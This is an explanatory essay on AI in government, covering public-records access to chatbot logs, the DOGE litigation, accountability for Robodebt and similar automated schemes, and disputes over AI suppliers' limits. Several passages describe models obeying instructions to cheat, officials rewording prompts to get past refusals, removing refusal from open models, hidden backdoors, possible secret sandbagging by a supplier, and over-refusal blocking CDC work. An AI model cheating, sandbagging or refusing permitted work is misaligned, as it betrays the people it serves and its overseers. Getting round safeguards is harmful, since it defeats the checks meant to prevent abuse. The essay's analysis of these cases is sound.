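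More than 3.4 million people across the government were using AI in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. Agencies may log everything their employees do on an AI system. The National Archives advises that such a log becomes a federal record if the agency uses it to investigate someone, but not merely because the agency keeps it. If an employee asks her office chatbot how to report her boss, her agency's security staff may see the question, while the public has no right to the log.

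### Chat logs in Britain and Washington State

Britain's information regulator, the ICO, reads British law more broadly. Its *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* advises that prompts and answers made for work are open to requests, and that an authority must search the AI tool itself if the tool keeps past conversations. An answer is not exempt just because it is wrong.

A minister who puts questions to a chatbot can leave a transcript that the public can obtain, whereas a conversation with an adviser normally leaves none. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, had said publicly that he used ChatGPT. After a request in early 2025, his department refused to release his whole history, then disclosed the part he had created as a minister. The questions in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2025) were not scandalous. He asked which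 podcasts he should appear on, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and how to explain antimatter.

Two news organisations in Washington State, Cascade PBS and the radio station KNKX, asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) reports that city staff had used it to summarise legislation, digest public comments and write to constituents. State guidance recommends labelling documents that AI helped to produce, but none of those the reporters reviewed had a label, according to HeraldNet, which ran the same story.

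In a more serious set of logs, an employee of the city of Bellingham asked ChatGPT for help tilting a large contract towards a preferred supplier (NWPB's *Unpacked* (2026)) and finding a way to "exclude" another (Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed*). An expert on procurement fraud told Cascade PBS that this sounded like a "major red flag", though he could not judge its legality without more facts, and there was no sign of a financial motive in the logs. The city opened an independent investigation. If the employee had asked a colleague instead, the reporters would have needed that colleague to tell them about the request.

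Such logs may become less revealing as officials learn that people can request them. Many governments also buy AI systems from contractors. In *Our transparency rules need to adapt to the rise of AI* (2025), the chief executive of the British charity mySociety argues that transparency law has not caught up with this.

### Is DOGE an agency?

FOIA applies to agencies, but not to the president's closest staff or to White House units that only advise him. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked DOGE for records about the mass dismissals of early 2025. DOGE refused, saying it was not an agency, and CREW sued.

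Bracken (2026) reports in *Supreme Court to decide if DOGE records will stay hidden* that Judge Christopher Cooper found in March 2025 that DOGE was probably an agency. The president's orders seemed to give it authority of its own, Musk and Trump had both described it that way, and it had exercised power over large parts of the government. Cooper ordered DOGE to process the request quickly. The government estimated that this would take three years even on a fast track, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Why will it take DOGE three years to respond*.

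Cooper then let CREW question DOGE about how it worked, so that he could settle its status. The government objected that DOGE was a "presidential advisory body" (U.S. DOGE Service (2025)). The objection has some force, because the exemption for presidential advisers would give them little protection if anyone could question them under oath just by filing a request. But CREW can hardly prove that DOGE did more than advise if it has no evidence of what DOGE did, and courts had allowed limited questioning in similar cases before.

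The Supreme Court stopped the questioning and ruled that CREW could not ask what DOGE had recommended or whether agencies had followed its advice. The D.C. Circuit then removed some of CREW's questions but still allowed it to obtain documents and question DOGE's acting head, according to CREW's *DC Circuit unanimously denies DOGE effort to block discovery*. The government appealed again, and on 13 October 2026 the justices agreed to hear the case. Bracken expects a ruling next summer, more than two years after the request. A similar suit by American Oversight has been waiting for this one since September 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Oversight v. U.S. Department of Government Efficiency*.

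People who sued over what DOGE did to them have learned more than people who asked for its records. In February 2026 Judge McMahon made the government disclose the names of DOGE's staff in the humanities case. The government's lawyers had warned of harassment, but she found no concrete evidence of that risk and wrote that the public is entitled to know who works for its government (Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s DOJ Losing Court Fights Over DOGE, Musk Secrecy* (2026)). A White House spokesman called the continuing lawsuits a "witch-hunt".

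If DOGE is not an agency, its records should fall under the Presidential Records Act, which Congress passed after Watergate. A White House official told Government Executive in 2025 that this was the only records law that applied to DOGE, Nextgov reported. The act requires the White House to preserve its records, but a president can keep some closed to the public for up to 12 years after leaving office.

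On 1 April 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Presidential Records Act was unconstitutional and that the president "need not further comply with its dictates", quoted in Point of Order's *OLC’s Attack on the Presidential Records Act* (2026). In May, Judge John Bates ordered White House staff to keep obeying the act while a challenge proceeds. His order names the DOGE Service, according to American Oversight's *Judge Grants Emergency Order Blocking Trump Administration From Disregarding Presidential Records Act* (2026). The government appealed, and the D.C. Circuit scheduled the argument for 16 November.

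If the government wins both cases, it will be harder to find out what DOGE did. FOIA and the Federal Records Act will not apply to DOGE because it will not count as an agency, and the Presidential Records Act will not bind it either. Only court orders in particular lawsuits would then require it to keep its prompts.

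## Who answers when a government's automated decision is wrong?

People can find out what a government's system did and still not know who should answer for it. In a widely used 2007 definition by the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens, an official is accountable if she has to explain her conduct to a court, a parliament or someone else who can question her, judge what she did and impose consequences.

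An automated decision usually involves several people who each know only part of it. The caseworker who sends a demand for money may not know how the computer calculated the amount. The programmer knows that but may not know the law. If he works for a contractor, he may have to explain himself only to the agency. The minister can say that her officials told her the system was lawful. Anyone who wants to judge them has to find out who knew what, often years later, when some of them have left the government and can no longer be dismissed.

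The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) uses the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement that lets responsibility get lost. It argues that ethics sinks come from how people design a system and the office around it, and that AI does not make them inevitable. The best-documented failures support this argument, because they involved much simpler technology.

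### Dividing a year's income by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. Australians on benefits who also worked had to report their earnings every fortnight, because their benefit each fortnight depended on what they earned in it. According to NACC (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, the scheme took the tax office's yearly figure for a person's income, divided it by the number of fortnights, and compared the average with what she had reported. If the average was higher, she had to show that she had not under-reported her earnings. If she could not, the government demanded money back, in some cases for benefits paid as early as 2010.

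Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Her A$13,000 in earnings averages A$500 a fortnight over the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), the system uses that average to calculate that she was overpaid by A$200 for each fortnight on benefits. The government then demands A$2,600 that she doesn't owe.

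Averaging is reliable only for people whose earnings hardly change. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed government data on the scheme, found that almost nobody who earned money while on benefits had such steady earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. One former student, Deanna Amato, learned of a supposed debt of just over A$3,200 when the government took her tax refund. After she sued, officials asked her employers what they had paid her and cut the debt to A$1.48, Progress in Political Economy reports.

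Before the scheme, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on a law blog. By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week (LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*). In all, it unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Mothers later testified that their children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

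### What officials knew

The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) reports that lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in 2014 that debts calculated this way might not comply with the law. It also reports that the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had tested averaging that year and that just over 95 percent of the averaged debts differed from those staff calculated by hand.

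When Social Services objected again in January 2015, Human Services removed words such as "averaging" from the proposal but kept the method. The version that reached a Cabinet committee in March said there would be "no change to how income is assessed". Ministers who had not followed the drafting were therefore likely to approve averaging without knowing it.

By the end of 2016 newspapers were reporting many complaints, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, began an inquiry. Social Services gave his office the 2014 advice along with a false explanation that the scheme had changed since then. In April 2017 he reported that the scheme complied with the law, and it ran for another two and a half years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that an appeals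 tribunal ruled against averaging in many individual cases. But nobody routinely published rulings at that level, so a win usually helped only the person who had appealed.

Robodebt shows that career officials cannot always be relied on to resist abuses. Some did object, including Colleen Taylor, who worked on these debts and wrote to the head of Human Services in early 2017 to explain what was going wrong. But other career officials had designed the scheme and concealed its legal problem, under heavy pressure to find savings. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, was dismayed by "the lengths to which public servants were prepared to go to oblige ministers".

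### Who paid for it

In 2021 the judge who approved the first settlement thought ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable. He saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to assume a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission, which could compel people to testify, concluded that several officials had been dishonest. It referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, including Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister.

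The anti-corruption commission (NACC) at first refused to investigate. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a retired judge reversed the decision. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, reports that Mark Withnell of Human Services engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services did so by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services.

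It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not hear key admissions they had made to investigators and the remaining evidence was too weak. Laws that force witnesses to answer questions often stop prosecutors from using the answers, so an inquiry that gets a full explanation may make punishment less likely.

The commission blamed the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that their advice was misleading, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed this as clearing him of misleading Cabinet. The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) reports the Greens' complaint that the scheme's "architects" had "walked away scot-free". A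 minister can still be responsible for asking whether a scheme meant to save a billion dollars is legal, even though he cannot check every formula and it would be unfair to call him corrupt because others misled him.

A separate inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times, including 12 breaches by Campbell (SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had asked for the law to be changed so that agency heads could face disciplinary findings after leaving their posts.

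Taxpayers paid the compensation. The government refunded the money it had collected and added A$112 million under the first settlement. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, and some people will wait until at least mid-2028 for their share, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people registered, so the average payment will be around A$3,800. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. That total seems to include the A$1.763 billion in cancelled debts, which the government had no right to claim, because those debts, the two settlements and the costs of the second add up to about that much.

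### Parents in the Netherlands, workers in Michigan

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare-benefit cheats, mostly between 2005 and 2019. A parent who could not account for a small part of her childcare costs often had to repay a whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 a risk model helped choose whom to check, partly based on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who reviewed applications with high risk scores got no explanation of the scores.

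The model learned from past cases, which made it the closest to modern AI of the systems described here. But people had chosen the all-or-nothing repayment rule, and the Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld it until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed ministers, parliament and judges as well as the tax authority. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month. In March 2021 his party again won the most seats, and he stayed in office until 2024.

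In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, and for nearly two years it often did so without any human involvement. Like Robodebt, MiDAS could spread a worker's earnings evenly over several months and flag a mismatch with her weekly reports. It then sent her a questionnaire, sometimes through an online account she no longer used. If she did not reply within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud, and the penalty was four times the supposed overpayment. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 of these automatic findings and found no fraud in 93 percent of them. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

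### Do voters blame a leader less if a machine decided?

If people blame officials less for a decision made by a machine, a government has a reason to automate its least popular decisions. In a laboratory experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), people who handed a task to a machine escaped punishment for a bad result more easily than people who handed it to another person. Bigman and colleagues (2023) ran eight studies on sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less inclined to hold the organisation responsible.

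In the experiment closest to government, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) asked Americans about judges who followed or rejected an algorithm's advice, and found no sign that the advice protected a judge from blame. This result may differ from those of the hiring studies because a judge who takes advice still visibly makes the decision, whereas in the hiring studies the algorithm made it. If so, the people most likely to escape blame are those who approved a system years before it harmed anyone.

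Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked how AI affects people's trust in government and their sense of control over it. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Each of 1,198 people in Britain read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare and bail. The researchers randomly varied whether each description had officials doing the work, AI doing it with benefits such as greater efficiency, or AI doing it with the same benefits plus a paragraph about a risk.

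Describing only the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, a moderate effect of 0.36 standard deviations. It also increased people's sense that they were losing control, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale (0.25 standard deviations). The risk paragraphs had a much larger effect:

| Description | Average sense of lost control (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
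| AI, and the state can no longer manage without it | 5.43 |
| AI, and its decisions are hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| AI, and its decisions are hard to understand | 5.43 |

Each of the three risk paragraphs also lowered trust below the level for human officials, and about two thirds of the people who read one wanted the government to use less AI.

The rise in trust may have little to do with AI. The descriptions of AI included a promise of better service and the description of human officials did not, so people might have trusted a government that hired more clerks just as much. But better service does not explain why they also felt less in control. Participants answered minutes after reading a text, so their answers are weak evidence of how people would vote after living with such a system for years. Still, voters who are pleased with a fast tax refund may not ask who could correct a mistake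 in it.

### Putting a person in the loop

Governments usually promise that a human will review the machine's recommendations. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. He also warned that promising human review can make a bad system look acceptable.

Some of the clearest evidence on over-reliance comes from medicine. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read breast scans alongside assessments that they were told came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of scans correctly when the assessment was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent.

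Officials do not always defer so readily. In three Dutch experiments, one with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that people followed an algorithm no more than they followed a human expert. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. These staff had talked to the callers and could look at the families' records, so they could compare the score with other information. The Dutch officials who reviewed childcare claims were given no reason for reviewing a family except an unexplained score.

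Human review can work if the reviewer has independent information, enough time and the authority to say no. Schmitz and Bryson similarly argue that staff who use an AI system must be able to verify that it is working correctly. Without these conditions, the reviewer is mainly there to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

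### American rules for "high-impact" AI

The "high-impact" label in the federal AI inventory comes from rules that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies to AI that is the main basis of a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. Agencies have to test and monitor such a system, assess its likely impact in writing, train its operators and provide human oversight. They also have to offer people who are harmed a timely human review and an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system.

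An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if following it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. Waivers are sensible for emergencies, but the officer who grants one works for the agency that wants it. The rules come from a memo, so a president can change them without Congress.

A larger gap in the rules is that their definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. An American version of Robodebt would probably not count as AI, since dividing by 26 is such a rule, and much of MiDAS might not count either. The Royal Commission avoided this problem by making recommendations for all automated decisions. It wanted agencies to explain in plain language how they automate decisions, publish the rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and give people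 a clear way to seek review. It also proposed a body to audit the systems.

### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a virtual minister called Diella would gradually take over decisions on public contracts and free them of corruption. Diella began as an assistant on the government's website for public services. The idea has some appeal in a country where officials have often taken bribes, because software can't take them, but the people who write its instructions or the conditions of a tender still could.

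The law changed much less than the announcement suggested. Albania's constitution allows only people who could stand for parliament to become ministers, which rules out software. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so legally he answers for it, which is better than pretending the software could. Schmitz and Bryson point out that a bureaucracy can hold its members to account because people care about their pay, careers and staying out of prison. Diella has no pay, career or freedom to lose. But Rama cannot read every tender, and if a contract goes to the wrong company he can say, as ministers did in Australia, that he relied on what others told him.

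## Would AI systems, or the companies that supply them, refuse an unlawful order?

Some officials refuse unlawful orders because of fears or convictions that software does not have. Lawfare expects that developers will build government AI to obey the people in charge of it, and ultimately the president, unless the law requires otherwise. But a developer could train an AI system to refuse some orders, and a supplier could refuse to sell it for some purposes.

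### How often language models obey

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how often people and language models obey instructions to cheat. Many of its experiments used a game in which a player reports die rolls and earns more for higher numbers. In some versions, a participant wrote instructions for a person or a language model to report the rolls for her. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, such as reporting a six every time, people obeyed in roughly 25 to 40 percent of cases. The models obeyed in roughly 58 to 98 percent, depending on the model and the task.

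Explicitly banning cheating at that particular task made the models obey less often, but usually did not stop them completely. An agency that relied on such bans would have to think of each abuse in advance.

These results are weak evidence of how a current model would respond to an order to audit a senator. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, the models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which developers have since replaced. Cheating at dice is also a minor offence, and developers train models harder to refuse serious ones. The people who refused to cheat did not risk their careers by refusing, so officials may refuse less often.

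Another result may matter more for government. When participants only had to set the machine a goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, more than 80 percent of them cheated. They could get dishonest reports without asking for them. Similarly, an official who tells an AI agent to recover as much money as possible has not ordered anything unlawful, but the agent might choose an unlawful way to do so.

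An official can also repeat a refused request more easily with a model than with a person. A tax auditor would remember the first request and might warn her colleagues, whereas a model often starts each conversation with no record of the last one. If a model refuses nine requests out of ten and an official tries 20 different wordings, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 percent, assuming each attempt is independent.

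Some developers try to train models to refuse to take part in abuses of power. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a "constitution" saying that it wants its Claude models to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused. The document covers the company's general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. It also describes intended behaviour, so it is not evidence of what a model does under pressure.

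### Building the law into the system

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed legally requiring developers to design AI agents that refuse to break the law, even when their users order them to. They argued that this matters especially in government, and called agents that would obey any order "AI henchmen". Under their proposal, the law could give AI agents duties without rights.

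Such an agent would check whether an action was illegal before taking it, however the order was worded. This would be easy in some cases. For example, since 1998 it has been a crime for a president or his staff to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, so an agent that received a modern version of Nixon's list from the White House could recognise the crime. But if an official first turned the list into a neutral-looking rule that selected the same people, the agent would have to know where the rule came from to recognise the crime.

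In harder cases, the agent needs someone's interpretation of the law. It could use that of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which normally settles legal questions within the executive branch. But that office has called the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional, and an agent that deferred to it could have started deleting records before a judge intervened.

The agent could instead predict what a court would decide. This would make it more independent of the president, but judges disagree, and one wrong prediction could stop lawful work in every agency that used the model. A more modest rule would follow American military law, which presumes that orders are lawful but does not require soldiers to obey a "patently illegal" one. An agent with that rule would refuse to help plan a massacre, but it would probably carry out a doubtful order that came with a plausible legal memo.

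Whoever trains the model decides much of what it treats as illegal. A few of the supplier's employees gain influence over the whole executive branch if the supplier trains it, while the president's appointees can weaken the limits meant to restrain him if the government does. Congress could set the standard and have someone outside the executive branch test the models. But Lawfare asks how Congress could be confident that a system met its legal requirements and had no hidden "backdoor" that made it behave lawlessly in certain conditions. For military AI, it also asks whether an enemy could exploit limits that commanders cannot override.

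### What a usage policy can do

A usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with a company's product. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, gives an unusually detailed account of how one works.

To protect the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic trains the model to behave as intended, runs software that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful use, and makes customers accept the policy. American defence and intelligence agencies mostly use a separate version, Claude Gov. Its monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot interrupt use. Anthropic also cannot read the military's prompts, or change or switch off a model once it is running on military systems.

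The policy for military users was therefore, as Lin wrote, "a purely contractual limit". If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out only if someone told it. It could then have complained, sued or refused to supply the next model.

Technical refusals are harder to ignore, but they can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners had to adjust the service so that the agency could do its job.

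### "All lawful uses"

The military had used Claude since 2024 and in July 2025 gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

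Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. The company also said that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic wanted some limits stricter than the law, so the dispute was not about an order that everyone agreed was unlawful. The Pentagon wanted no limits beyond the law, which would leave it to decide, at least at first, what the law allowed.

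On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and called the company's concerns understandable, but said his other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would either declare it a danger to national security, by naming it a "supply chain risk" and so excluding it from military work, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

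On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, saying the company could not "in good conscience" accept. He acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had already offered to help it switch suppliers.

The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with it. The Treasury, the State Department and the personnel office were among the agencies that quickly stopped using Anthropic's products. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very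 close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a chance to respond first. She also found that the first law, passed in 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

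Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. But the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it, and many other technology suppliers could try to sabotage their products in the same way. Lin concluded that the main difference was that Anthropic had questioned the Pentagon and argued with it in public.

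The judge blocked the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers. The government could still choose another AI supplier in the ordinary way.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in the case about the second law. That law, passed in 2018, defines supply chain risk similarly but does not mention an "adversary". CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that, in the majority's reading, to "manipulate" a system could simply mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" its use could mean to decline to allow it. A supplier could therefore be a risk without a hostile motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by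 deceptive means.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make military operations fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon had not retaliated against Anthropic for its views.

The difference in wording explains some of the disagreement, but not the opposite findings about retaliation. Lin had strong evidence for her finding, because Michael had written in a memo that Anthropic's risk had increased as it became more hostile "through the press". The government's best evidence was about control. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits, which no commander would want to do during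 a battle. That is a good reason to buy a different model, but it does not explain why a company that makes parts for military trucks could not use Claude for its payroll.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law stands. Lawyers have advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

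### What other suppliers accepted

Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. OpenAI said its contract allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Much of the wording it first published relied on existing laws and Pentagon policies. OpenAI soon added an explicit ban on intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models on its own cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve employees with security clearances.

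In a memo to his staff, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater". Running the models on its own cloud could give OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. But a limit that refers to Pentagon policy is weaker than one spelled out in the contract, because the Pentagon can change its policy. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban such weapons.

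In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, proposed a similar clause for civilian agencies that would give them the right to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose. An executive order from July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". The president can therefore use procurement to influence both how a model answers and what agencies may do with it.

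### A veto that nobody elected

Companies have refused the government before. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency asked telephone companies for their customers' call records without a court order. Qwest refused because its lawyers thought the request was illegal. Its refusal kept its own customers' records out of the programme, but the programme continued with help from AT&T and other companies. In 2008, Congress protected those companies from lawsuits over their help.

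Refusals also depend on who runs the company. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its employees protested, and it promised not to build AI for weapons. It withdrew that promise in February 2025. Employees may be a more lasting check than company policy, since AI companies still need skilled engineers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor.

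The democratic objection is still serious. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Voters cannot remove company executives. If one company's executives can block a surveillance programme they think is wrong, another's could block a tax audit programme or a vaccination campaign that voters chose.

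If a company openly declines a contract, the government can look for another supplier and the public can judge the company's argument. A company that secretly trained a model to perform badly on tasks the company disliked would be acting like an official who pretends to obey an order while obstructing it. The Pentagon had a legitimate interest in preventing that, although Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had planned it.

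The government can also make an open refusal very expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of its Pentagon agreement. A smaller company might not have survived long enough to win in court. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a supplier that voluntarily built legal limits into its models might count as a supply chain risk, because the limits could deny the military a use it wanted. If Congress required the limits, suppliers would not have to take that chance, and voters could hold members of Congress responsible for the limits.

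None of this restrains a government that uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer's licence may forbid some uses, but the developer cannot see what users do or withdraw the copies they already have. Users can also remove a model's training to refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) compared the internal activity of 13 open models as they processed harmful and harmless requests, and found one pattern in each that largely controlled refusal. Suppressing that pattern mostly stopped the models from refusing and left nearly all their other abilities intact. An agency with a few capable engineers could do the same, and then only the engineers could refuse an unlawful order.

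## Could AI make the checks stronger?

The people who restrain an executive can use AI too. An auditor can use a language model to read contracts, and someone who has lost her benefits can use one to write her appeal.

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty needs a state strong enough to keep order and provide services, and a society strong enough to restrain it. They call a state too weak to protect anyone's rights an "absent Leviathan", and one that overpowers its society a "despotic Leviathan". Free countries are in the corridor between the two, and stay there only if state and society keep pace with each other.

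Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply this to AI that can match skilled adults at a wide range of mental work. They think such AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Cheap surveillance could let a government dominate its citizens. But if private groups adopt AI much faster than the government, they could hide their money and activities so well that the state can no longer govern. On this view, keeping AI out of government is also dangerous, and a country that adopts it there has to strengthen its courts, legislature and press at the same time.

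The corridor is a metaphor, and nobody can measure how close a country is to its edge. A legislature also can't use it to work out how much its auditors must improve to offset a new surveillance system. But some auditors and reporters have used AI for years, so there is evidence of what they have gained.

### Screening Brazil's purchases

Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General (CGU), which audits the executive from within, built ALICE, a program that checks what public bodies plan to buy. In 2016 the CGU shared it with the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), which audits the executive on behalf of Congress.

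Public bodies publish more than 500 calls for tender a day. ALICE collects them, looks for about 40 kinds of risk and alerts auditors. The OECD's *Robot Alice*, which relies on the CGU's own figures, reports that the program analysed 190,923 purchases in 2023 and that its alerts led to 203 audits, or about one for every 940 purchases. These audits take eight days, while traditional ones take more than 400. Auditors can therefore step in before the government signs a contract, instead of finding the problem after it has spent the money.

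Between 2019 and 2022, ALICE's alerts led to the suspension or cancellation of bids worth more than R$9.7 billion. The savings were much smaller, at R$1.3 billion by the CGU's estimate, because an agency can correct a suspended tender and go ahead with it.

Menezes (2022) studied the TCU's use of ALICE from 2017 to 2020 and found that it had helped prevent about R$291 million in improper spending. But its use led to few officials facing consequences for fraud or corruption. One reason may be that there is little to punish when a purchase is stopped in time.

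The TCU is now testing a version that uses language models to compare the prices of similar items. *ALICE 360 V2* (2025), a TCU presentation on the pilot, reports that one audit team completed four investigations in the three hours that one used to take. Auditors in the state of Mato Grosso do Sul carried out inspections and confirmed some of the overpricing the system had found. The presentation gives a "success rate" of 70 to 75 percent and argues that greater accuracy would cost too much. It gives the same figure for reading scanned documents, so it is unclear what the rate measures.

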